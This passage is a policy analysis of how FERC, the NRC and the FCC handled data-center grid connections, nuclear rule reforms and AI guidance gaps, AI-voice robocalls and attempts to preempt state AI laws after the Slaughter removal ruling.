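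Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC's separate orders may bring reform with less litigation than a national rule, but they allow the six grid operators to adopt different reforms. Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* notes that the orders do not apply to utilities outside the regional operators' territory, which includes much of the Southeast. FERC left the original docket open, so it could still write a national rule that covers those utilities.

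FERC allowed operators to ask for up to 90 more days, and five of the six filed detailed plans on 16 November, about when such an extension would have run out. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) describes PJM's plan to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. The plan takes up Wright's idea of joint study, but a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a customer alone. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and clearer costs. Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) stresses how much the plans differ.

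The division between federal and state authority has already limited one reform. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had no matching new generation, as Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports. The commissioners found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. A president who controlled all five votes would face the same limit, because only Congress can change it. FERC can make the handling of a utility's transmission request faster and fairer, but it cannot order a state to approve a power plant.

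### FERC after *Slaughter*

Lawyers disagree about whether FERC's members are still protected from removal. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, pointed out that the Supreme Court did not expressly strike down FERC's removal clause. Joel Eisen, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thought no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing a member of FERC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported both views on the day of the ruling. Troutman Energy Report described the ruling as ending protection at agencies "such as FERC".

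Peskoe is right that the judgment covers only the FTC. Eisen is probably right about the outcome of a lawsuit, because FERC has all three of the powers that led the majority to call the FTC executive.

Steptoe reports that several former FERC commissioners asked the Court for an exception for agencies that set rates, comparable to the one for the Federal Reserve. The argument suits FERC's work on data centers fairly well, since the June orders concern the terms and rates of transmission service. But the same commissioners also approve reliability standards and impose penalties, so a court would have to protect them from removal in all of these roles or in none. The majority in *Slaughter* showed little interest in extending the Federal Reserve's exception.

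Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, expects the ruling to change how commissioners behave. She recalled that FERC had resisted Trump's efforts to favor coal in his first term, and strongly doubted that it would do so again. The 2018 vote partly supports her, because commissioners rejected a proposal from the president who had appointed most of them. But it does not show that protection from removal gave them the courage to do so. Grid operators and former commissioners of both parties supported them, and the law required evidence that Perry had not supplied. After *Slaughter*, the law still requires such evidence, but a commissioner who points out that it is missing risks dismissal.

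*Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) reported a month after the ruling that the commissioners played down the change. Laura Swett, the Republican chair, said that FERC's mission and duties had not changed. LaCerte thought that anyone who would give in for fear of being fired probably did not deserve the job. David Rosner, a Democrat, said he would follow the statute. These statements are weak evidence about how the commissioners would vote under pressure, because sitting commissioners can hardly say in public that they expect to give in.

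Outsiders were more worried. Jon Wellinghoff, a former chair, warned that the loss of independence would leave consumers exposed to the worst side of competitive markets (Trabish, 2026, *Former FERC officials concerned about Supreme Court Slaughter decision impacts*). Christie, who agreed with the ruling, asked whether the executive branch would now tell FERC how to decide a rate case. Commissioners must decide such cases on the evidence the parties present, and FERC restricts private contact with people outside the agency. Christie feared that lobbyists would go to the White House instead of following those rules. Swett answered that the restrictions rest on due process and survive the ruling. Peskoe could imagine a president claiming that applying them to the president is unconstitutional.

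That dispute matters for data centers because FERC chose formal cases over a national rule. The White House may openly comment on a rule and can review a significant one through OIRA. FERC's orders to named grid operators mostly fall outside that review, and the limits on private contact probably apply once parties contest an order. By declining to write Wright's rule, FERC may have reduced the White House's influence over this work, whether or not it intended to.

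Practical limits may protect the commissioners better than the statute does. Trump wants new gas pipelines and faster grid connections for data centers, and without three members FERC cannot issue pipeline certificates or adopt new rules. Stephen Snyder, a lawyer for companies that FERC regulates, called the agency "a fairly hot stove to touch" because interference could make the grid less reliable. Mark Chenoweth, whose organization supported Trump in *Slaughter*, expected few firings when the other party controls a chamber of Congress, since the Senate could refuse to confirm replacements. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, which makes his point more relevant. But Trump had already used his new power against members of a bipartisan election commission by the time Farah wrote.

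By late July 2026 the president had not fired any FERC commissioner, so no court had directly tested their protection from removal. A pending case, *American Efficient v. FERC*, concerns the agency's power to penalize companies. FERC can propose a fine, but if a company refuses to pay, the agency must sue in federal court, where a judge considers the facts afresh. Steptoe reports that PJM used a FERC penalty order, before any such trial, to demand tens of millions of dollars in collateral. If the courts decide that this denies a company its right to a jury, FERC may find it harder to enforce its rules. That could eventually matter for data centers, which will face penalties once they register with NERC.

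### Faster connections and the control of AI risk

FERC's record in 2026 is good evidence that a commission can act on data centers without a presidential order, but it provides little evidence about the control of AI risk. The June orders define a large customer by its size, voltage and location, so they treat a data center that trains a frontier model the same as one that stores videos or a steel mill with the same demand. The July order does single out computing sites, but only because their power equipment reacts to faults in ways that can disturb the grid.

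If a president told FERC to connect a data center only after its operator had tested its models for dangerous abilities, the commission would still have to justify that condition under the Federal Power Act, even if the president threatened to fire any commissioner who refused. FERC has an authority gap here because the Act concerns rates, discrimination and the reliability of the grid, and a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon affects none of these. FERC would have a better argument for requiring a data center to protect its power controls against hackers, but that rule would defend the grid and would not cover the model.

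Faster connections may also increase some AI risks by letting developers train larger models before regulators or testers are ready for them. Supporters of Wright's proposal see the speed as good for the economy and national security. FERC has no mandate to choose between these views, and its engineers study the power grid, not AI.

The new registration rules would give NERC a list of large computing sites and their owners, which a body that monitors frontier models could still use to see where big training runs might take place. The list would not be enough to identify those runs, since a site's electricity use does not show whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. NERC will collect the list to keep the grid stable, so somebody else would have to ask for it and arrange to share it.

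## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: presidential orders before the ruling

President Trump gave the NRC direct orders, whereas he could put a proposal before FERC only through his energy secretary, and FERC's members could reject it. On 23 May 2025, thirteen months before *Slaughter*, he signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations by fixed dates. Three weeks later he fired one of its five members, although the statute allowed removal only for cause. The commission has done much of what he asked, though late. In 2024 it had also received a list of AI gaps in its guidance. Trump's order does not mention the list, and the commission has made less progress on it.

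### An order with dates

In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the text of the order, Trump names the commission and writes "shall" where Biden's AI orders had used an encouragement clause. The order's nine months for proposing a complete revision of regulations and guidance ended on 23 February 2026, and its 18 months for finishing ended on 23 November 2026. Among other things, the commission had to:

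- Decide within 18 months whether to license a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The commission bills applicants by the hour, and fixed caps on those bills mean that a slow review costs the agency money.
- Reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, and the related standard that exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable".
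- Accept safety results from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, and examine only the new risks of commercial use.
- Set a high bar for demanding design changes once construction has begun.
- Shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the minimum the law requires.

Trump also told the commission to cut its staff, though offices that license new reactors could grow. He told it to assign at least 20 officials to draft the new rules. The order applies only as far as existing law allows, and no outsider can sue to enforce it.

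### Christopher Hanson's dismissal

On 13 June 2025, Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, received a dismissal note signed by the White House's deputy director for presidential personnel. The dismissal took effect immediately, according to Behr (2025) in *White House fires NRC commissioner*. Hanson said that Trump had acted without cause. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", as Siegel and Tamborrino (2025) reported in *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner*. That reason concerns policy and is not one of the three statutory grounds for removal.

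The Senate had confirmed Hanson the year before to a new term running until 2029. Hanson was one of three Democrats on the commission, so the firing ended the party's majority and left a 2–2 split. The commission still had a quorum, and an NRC spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the commission had worked with fewer than five members before (*NRC Commissioner Hanson terminated by President Trump*, 2025).

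Supporters and critics of nuclear power both objected to Hanson's firing. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes the technology, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, called the firing an attack on the agency's integrity in *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025). Hanson would have had a strong legal case in June 2025, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding, but a commissioner in the same position would probably lose after *Slaughter*.

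### Which rules the commission finished

The commission missed the first deadline, in February, for most of its proposals. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power and the reforms, lists 15 proposed rules that appeared between 3 March and 27 July 2026 in its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The table shows the status of the main rules in mid-November, with the planned dates the commission listed on 1 September.

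| Subject | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contested license hearings | 3 March 2026 | Announced 30 October 2026 |
| Use of Energy and Defense Department reactor tests | 2 April 2026 | Announced 22 October 2026 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | No earlier proposal | Announced 12 November 2026 |
| Microreactors | 1 May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
| Security at nuclear sites | 26 June 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
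| Environmental reviews | 7 July 2026 | Planned for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 15 July 2026 | Planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | 16 July 2026 | Planned for February 2027 |

The commission had also completed several shorter rules, such as those on yearly fees and public records requests. In March 2026 its officials still expected to meet the November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the chair, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

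White House review took up some of the time that the president had allowed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) gives an average of 70 days for reviews of NRC rules. That average includes four unfinished reviews, one of which had lasted 358 days. The 20 completed reviews averaged 63 days. The environmental proposal spent 104 days at OIRA. But the commission sent OIRA its largest proposal, on reactor licensing, on 20 May, almost three months after it was due to be published, so review does not explain most of that delay.

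The public had 46 days to comment on the licensing proposal, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In June the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked the commission to hold a public meeting on the order's rules. The commission replied a month later by pointing to the comment periods and to public meetings held by its staff (NRC, 2026).

The commission narrowed the advisory committee's work through a direct final rule, a shortened procedure that agencies use for changes they expect nobody to dispute. That is a surprising choice for a cut in independent safety review. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues such as first-of-a-kind designs, and its chair supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

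### Speed against independence

The administration argues that caution also does harm, partly because other ways of making electricity harm people, for example through pollution. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 civilian reactors that developers went on to complete, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the commission's aversion to remote risks. Construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged new reactors, so the figures do not show how much the regulator contributed. The administration's better argument is that Congress asked for some of the changes it seeks. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

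Trump wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, and the order names AI among the industries that need the power. Nieh argued in June 2026 that regulators must license reactors faster because demand is growing rapidly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

Defenders of independence answer that Congress insulated the commission from presidents because public safety depended on it, as House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats argued in *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). Justice Sotomayor also mentioned nuclear safety in her *Slaughter* dissent. The argument fits nuclear safety well because a president can take credit for new reactors within a few years, while a weakened rule may not contribute to an accident for decades.

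In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the commission's independence, partly because the White House must approve its rule changes. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the commission follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions and would not approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline.

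The final rules partly support Nieh. Applicants who use government test data must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and must identify how the commercial reactor differs from the tested one (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The new hearing rule starts hearings earlier and sets a target of about six months for the simplest cases, but it does not change the safety standards for a license (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

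The radiation proposal is better evidence for the critics. Trump had already called the existing models "flawed" when he told the commission to reconsider them. The commission then proposed to drop a principle that has limited Americans' exposure to radiation for 50 years and that other countries have adopted, as ABC News reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The commission may have good scientific reasons, but if it adopts the change, it will have to convince a court that it relied on them and not on the president's conclusion.

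### The 2024 study of AI gaps

The commission began looking for AI gaps in its rules in June 2023, well before Trump's order. It hired the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit research organization, and published the institute's report in October 2024. The researchers began with the commission's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its regulations, because the guides are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, sets out the three questions they asked:

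1. Can a plant use AI for the work the guide covers?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
3. Does the guide give enough help in evaluating the AI?

Of more than 500 guides, 71 had potential gaps. The researchers then checked the regulations for conflicts with AI and sorted the gaps in the guides into eight categories.

| Category | The problem |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does the task |
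| Special computations | Too little help in judging a calculation done by AI |
| Testing before and during startup | AI systems may need extra tests |
| Control room conditions | Guides protect the people inside, but a fully autonomous plant would mainly need to protect equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that staff do the checks; this category has the most guides |
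| Safety software | Advice is adequate for software in general but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety | Only certified professionals may do certain work |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators must still practice, or when AI should hand control back to them |

Most regulations posed no obstacle to AI, because they require a plant to complete an action but don't require a human to do it. The NRC describes its regulatory framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance may help.

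### Two uses of AI under the NRC's rules

Suppose a guide recommends that technicians test a backup pump every month. The plant's operator instead wants to use AI software that continuously monitors the pump's vibration and temperature and calls for a test only when something looks wrong. The software can fall within the guide's scope, since the purpose of testing is to know that the pump will start when needed. But the guide is written for tests run by people and does not explain how an inspector should judge the software.

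An inspector would have good reason to ask for more evidence. If pumps of this type have failed only three times in 20 years, the software has few failures to learn from. Detecting all three in a trial would prove little, because software that catches only 70% of failures would do that about 34% of the time. The inspector would also need to know what the software does when a sensor breaks. The commission could answer these questions in a new guide, probably without changing a regulation.

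Calculating what happens in an accident is harder. A reactor designer might train an AI model on thousands of earlier simulations and use it to predict how hot the fuel would get if a cooling pipe broke. Designers usually check such a model by holding back some simulations and seeing whether it predicts them as well as the ones it trained on. That check is weak for an accident unlike any in the data, so the researchers wanted AI systems to recognize unfamiliar inputs and stop errors from spreading.

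The regulations on emergency core cooling require physics-based models with particular features, and guidance cannot override them. The commission would have to change the rule or grant this designer an exemption.

### What the commission did about the gaps

The researchers recommended writing a few general guides on AI instead of changing all 71. They suggested that the guides cover data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and documentation of AI calculations, and proposed a pilot project. A staff working group then considered nine options. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) reported in September 2025 that the group preferred new guidance, which could range from a simple desk guide for staff to one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its less desirable options included writing a new rule and changing nothing. Dennis also warned that without guidance,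 neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

In October 2025 the NRC promised to develop its AI framework further within 12 months. A year later, the achievements listed on its AI page included a strategic plan and a September 2026 workshop, but no new guide. In November the commission still described the 2024 study as a foundation for future work. This is an action gap, because the commission already has authority over safety equipment in nuclear plants, whether or not it uses AI, and its own study identified the missing guidance.

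Plants are adopting AI before the guidance is out. At a 2024 NRC workshop, companies described AI tools for maintenance, reactor core management and operator training, and the industry asked for a "sandbox" in which to try AI for safety-related work with the regulator (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). In 2026 companies offered AI to nearly all of the 94 U.S. reactors, and most accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is a virtual assistant that the company Atomic Canyon launched in August (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). An assistant is very different from software that controls a reactor, so the missing guidance probably matters less now than it will if plants automate safety tasks.

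AI tools now also exist for both writing and reviewing license applications. At the 2024 workshop, Microsoft presented a tool that drafts applications for small reactors. In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that it saves months. Faster reviews could help a smaller agency meet an 18-month deadline. But if similar models write an application and help check it, the review could be weaker because both might miss the same error.

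### Did the order leave room for AI safety?

Trump's order mentions AI once, as a user of nuclear power. It also encourages "emerging technologies" that speed up the modeling and approval of reactor designs, which could include AI, but it assigns no work on the safety of AI inside plants. None of the rules on the NRC's March 2026 list has AI in its title.

The deadlines may have slowed the commission's AI work, but it had other opportunities to do it. The commission had to rewrite most of its regulations while reducing its staff, and the AI work had no comparable deadline. However, it had the study for seven months before Trump signed the order. Its staff did not want an AI rule anyway, and a desk guide would have needed few people. The order also covered guidance documents, so the commission could have added AI advice while revising them.

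The faster schedule makes the missing guidance a more serious problem. The order allows the 18-month licensing clock to stop only when the applicant is at fault, so reviewers who receive a design with AI in a safety system would have to work out how to evaluate it while the clock runs. If they found a flaw after construction began, the higher bar for design changes could make it harder to correct. The advisory committee could probably still examine the first such system as a novel technology, but it might not examine later ones.

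Removal at will would add little to a president's ability to close this gap. Trump gave the commission orders and fired a commissioner while the old protection was still in force, and a president who wanted AI guidance for reactors could have included it in those orders with a deadline. The commission responds quickly to small instructions. Within a month of Trump's September 2026 order to call AI "Super Intelligence", it was changing the wording on its website. Guidance for AI in safety systems would take longer because it requires specialists, and the 2025 order told the commission to cut its staff.

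## The FCC: AI-generated calls and state AI laws

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that the protections in a 1991 telephone law cover AI-generated voices. No president had required it to do so, and President Biden's 2023 order only encouraged it to look at AI robocalls. In December 2025, President Trump directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws. Congress gave the FCC power over telephone calls, but probably not over AI models. Public accounts up to late November 2026 mention no such proceeding.

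### Old law, new kind of voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Except in emergencies, a caller needs the recipient's consent to make such a call to a mobile phone. The rules for home landlines are looser. In 2024 a political caller could make up to three such calls to a landline in 30 days without consent.

According to Inside Global Tech (2024), the FCC found in a declaratory ruling on 8 February 2024 that the law's restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices", even when a live agent controls the voice. A declaratory ruling explains how existing law applies, so the FCC did not need a new rule. Congress wrote the law when artificial voices meant recordings and crude synthesizers, and without the ruling a caller could have argued that it did not cover a program that listens and answers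 in a natural voice. Telemarketers who use an AI-generated voice need the recipient's written consent.

Under a unanimous FCC ruling, calls with AI-generated voices are legal on the same conditions as other artificial-voice calls, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. For example, a pharmacy can use a cloned voice to remind customers about prescriptions if they have agreed to such calls. The FCC (2024) overstated the ruling in its press release, which announced that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

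The ruling applied existing penalties to AI calls. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, and state attorneys general can sue too. A campaign of 10,000 unlawful calls could cost the caller between $5 million and $15 million.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in those lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial". Judges would probably still accept the FCC's reading, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

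### The fake Biden calls and the unfinished rules

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the AI recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

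The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a law against displaying a false number to defraud or harm people. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed a month earlier to pay $1 million in a case over the FCC's rules on verifying callers' numbers. Neither penalty depended on the AI ruling, which came after the calls. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the commission would have had a much harder case against him. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

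In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to reject a challenge to the FCC's power to impose such fines, Bode (2026) reported on Techdirt. AT&T and Verizon had argued that the FCC denied them a jury trial when it fined them for selling access to customers' location data.

In August 2024 the FCC also tried to go beyond consent by proposing that robocallers disclose their use of AI in calls and text messages, according to The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they’re using AI*. It planned to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to talk on the phone. The commission had not adopted the rules when Republican Brendan Carr succeeded Democrat Jessica Rosenworcel as chair in January 2025. No FCC draft on OIRA's May and July 2026 lists had AI in its title, so the proposal had probably stalled.

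By October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls before the midterm elections. The request included calls with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). If the FCC agreed, it would create an action gap, since it has the power to restrict these calls and knows their risks from the New Hampshire case.

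### Where the FCC's reach stops

Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio and over the companies that provide it. The 1991 law extended that authority to people who make calls. A company that develops a voice-cloning program is neither a provider nor a caller, unless it is involved enough in the calls to count as a caller. The FCC's power over a fake recording of a politician therefore depends on how the recording reaches people.

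| Where the recording appears | What the FCC can do |
|---|---|
| In an automated phone call | Enforce the rules on consent and caller ID, against the caller and sometimes the phone company |
| In a radio or television advertisement | Regulate the station; in July 2024 it proposed that stations disclose AI in political ads |
| In a video on a social network | Nothing about the video |
| In the voice-cloning program itself | Nothing about how the developer designs or tests it |

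The FCC lacks authority over the last two, and no commissioner can close that gap. States have passed laws that cover part of it, and twenty-three attorneys general described some of these laws to the FCC in December 2025. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*, they include laws on setting rents with AI, new consumer scams, identity protection in AI-generated content, and customers' right to opt out of important automated decisions.

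### What the December 2025 order told two chairmen to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to remove state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also objects to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thinks may force AI models to give false results. He proposes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

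He gave tasks to the chairmen of two independent agencies, in wording very different from Biden's.

| Clause | Who must act | Operative words | What the regulator could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, section 8(e) | The FCC | "is encouraged to consider" | Whether to do anything |
| 2025 order, section 6 | The FCC's chairman | "shall" start a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a standard | Whether to adopt a standard, and what to put in it |
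| 2025 order, section 7 | The FTC's chairman | "shall" issue a policy statement that "must explain" when federal law preempts state laws | Only the details |

Trump ordered the FCC only to consider a question, but he ordered the FTC to reach a particular conclusion. The FTC had to issue a statement explaining when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, so it could not conclude that the ban never overrides them.

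The president addressed the chairmen personally, which makes sense because they set their commissions' agendas. Both also had to consult his special advisor for AI and crypto.

A change in removal law does not explain the difference from 2023, since no statute protected FCC members from dismissal in either year. FTC members had express protection when Trump signed the order, three days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Slaughter*. He still used "shall" for both the FCC and the FTC, as he had for the NRC.

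### What the agencies had done by December 2026

Several parts of the order depend on a list of "onerous" state laws that the Commerce Department had to publish within 90 days. The FCC's own 90-day period begins only when that list appears. If the department had published it on time, the FCC would have had to start by 9 June 2026.

| Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
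| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 24 April |
| Commerce Department notice on denying some broadband money to states with such laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 24 April |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
| Recommendation to Congress for a national law | No date | Published on 20 March |
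| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None reported by late November |

The law firm Baker Botts gives the date of the task force and explains that the list was meant to come first. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports the missed deadlines and notes that these were hard assignments for agencies trying to write policies that would hold up in court. The November position comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviews the year's main attempts to override state laws. The review covers the order, the recommendation to Congress and the FTC's proposal, but mentions no FCC standard.

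Carr had seemed eager, posting the day after Trump signed the order that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). By 17 December he was promising only to be "open-minded" (Bracken, 2025, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order*). The order sets a deadline for the FCC but does not forbid an earlier start, so he could have gone ahead without the Commerce Department. He may have been waiting for its list or doubted the commission's authority.

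The president could have fired the secretary of commerce, who has no protection from removal, for missing the deadline on which the FCC's task depends. In this case, the president's instruction was held up because the work was difficult, and it was no easier for a Cabinet department than it would have been for a commission.

### Does the Communications Act cover AI models?

Before Trump's order, the FCC had already been looking for a legal basis to block state AI laws. The president's AI action plan of July 2025 had asked the commission to evaluate state AI rules, and in September FCC chair Carr told a cable industry conference that it might be able to block "heavy handed" ones. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts doubted it could.

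On 30 September, in an inquiry mostly about permits for laying cable, the FCC asked whether state AI laws effectively prohibit telephone service over wires. In a companion document on wireless networks issued the same day, it asked the public for "legal theories" for preempting such laws, according to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). Agencies often invite comment on their authority, but this request suggests that the FCC may not have a clear statute to rely on.

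Both documents point to the same few provisions:

- **Section 253** of the Communications Act lets the FCC override a state requirement that prohibits a company from providing telecommunications service, or has that effect.
- **Section 332(c)(7)** limits how states and cities may restrict the placement of wireless towers and antennas.

Some state AI laws could conceivably fall under section 253. The FCC would have a reasonable case if a state banned routing software that telephone companies need to run their networks. A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests is very different, because it does not stop anybody from offering telephone service.

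The attorneys general made this argument in their comments. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* quotes their view that the commission could not claim such power "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". Their filing, published by the California Attorney General's Office, gives examples of how widely businesses already use AI, from film recommendations to medical diagnosis and electronic court filing. If every law touching AI counted as affecting telecommunications, the FCC could override state rules in all these fields.

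Section 253 lets the FCC remove a state requirement, but it does not let the FCC write a reporting standard for AI developers. For that, the commission would need power over the developers themselves. Courts have let it use its general power only to support specific duties that Congress assigned it, and nothing in the Act assigns it the supervision of AI models.

The courts have also tied the power to preempt to the power to regulate. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot override state law unless Congress has given it power to act. During Trump's first term, the FCC decided that it lacked authority to regulate broadband providers as it regulates telephone companies, yet it tried to bar states from regulating them. A federal appeals court applied the 1986 rule in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) and rejected the blanket ban on state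 rules. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls it ironic that an agency that gave up authority over broadband now wants to preempt AI laws. AI models are further from the FCC's traditional field than broadband is.

### What courts owe the FCC's reading

The FCC would have had a better chance before *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider an agency's experience and they respect its choice where Congress has left it one. The FCC would therefore have to show that the best reading of a 1934 law, as amended, covers AI developers' safety reports.

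One FCC commissioner has applied this test to a much easier question, the rules the commission proposed in June 2026 to speed up permits for cable. *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (Gomez, 2026) supports asking the questions in the proposal but doubts that section 253 allows general rules. Gomez, a Democrat, reads the section as letting the FCC strike down individual state requirements after finding a violation in each case. If she is right, the FCC could not cancel state AI laws as a group. It would have to show how each law prevents somebody from providing telephone service.

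The June proposal grew out of the September 2025 inquiry, but its main provisions do not address the inquiry's question about AI laws. The FCC's official summary (2026) covers a 120-day limit for permits, caps on fees and limits on extra demands by local governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) also describes a new reference to states that regulate the price of broadband. The commission may return to AI, but the June proposals concern matters much closer to its statute.

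In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch wanted to read old grants of power to commissions narrowly, but no other justice joined him. That approach would make an FCC standard for AI models even harder to defend.

### Why the order cannot supply the authority

Only Congress can give the FCC the power it lacks. The Supreme Court applied this general principle in *Youngstown* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The word "shall" in Trump's order closed the mandate gap at the FCC but not the authority gap. The order reflects this limit by requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

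In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote does not change the meaning of the Communications Act, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress had implicitly given the FCC the power to override those laws decades earlier.

The FTC has a better starting point because its ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers most AI companies. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comment on its statement. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the statement targets companies that distort their systems' outputs away from what users reasonably expect and toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as an example to argue that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

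That accurately states the general rule, but the conflict is hard to show. Suppose a state requires an employer to check whether its AI hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants. The employer finds that it does, and the vendor changes the model. If the vendor tells its customers about the change, it has obeyed the state and deceived nobody. The two laws would conflict only if the state required the vendor to mislead people.

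Judges also give policy statements little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a rule, that federal drug labeling overrode state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC has no power to preempt laws that Congress has left in place. It also argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate, and that vague wording would let officials put informal pressure on developers. The First Amendment objection applies even if the FTC is right about preemption, because a later commission could use the same theory to decide that different outputs are inaccurate.

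The *Slaughter* ruling probably did not cause the vote, which came two days later. An FTC spokesman had told Axios in April that the statement would come very soon, and Trump had already removed the commissioners most likely to oppose it.

### Carr on whether the FCC is independent

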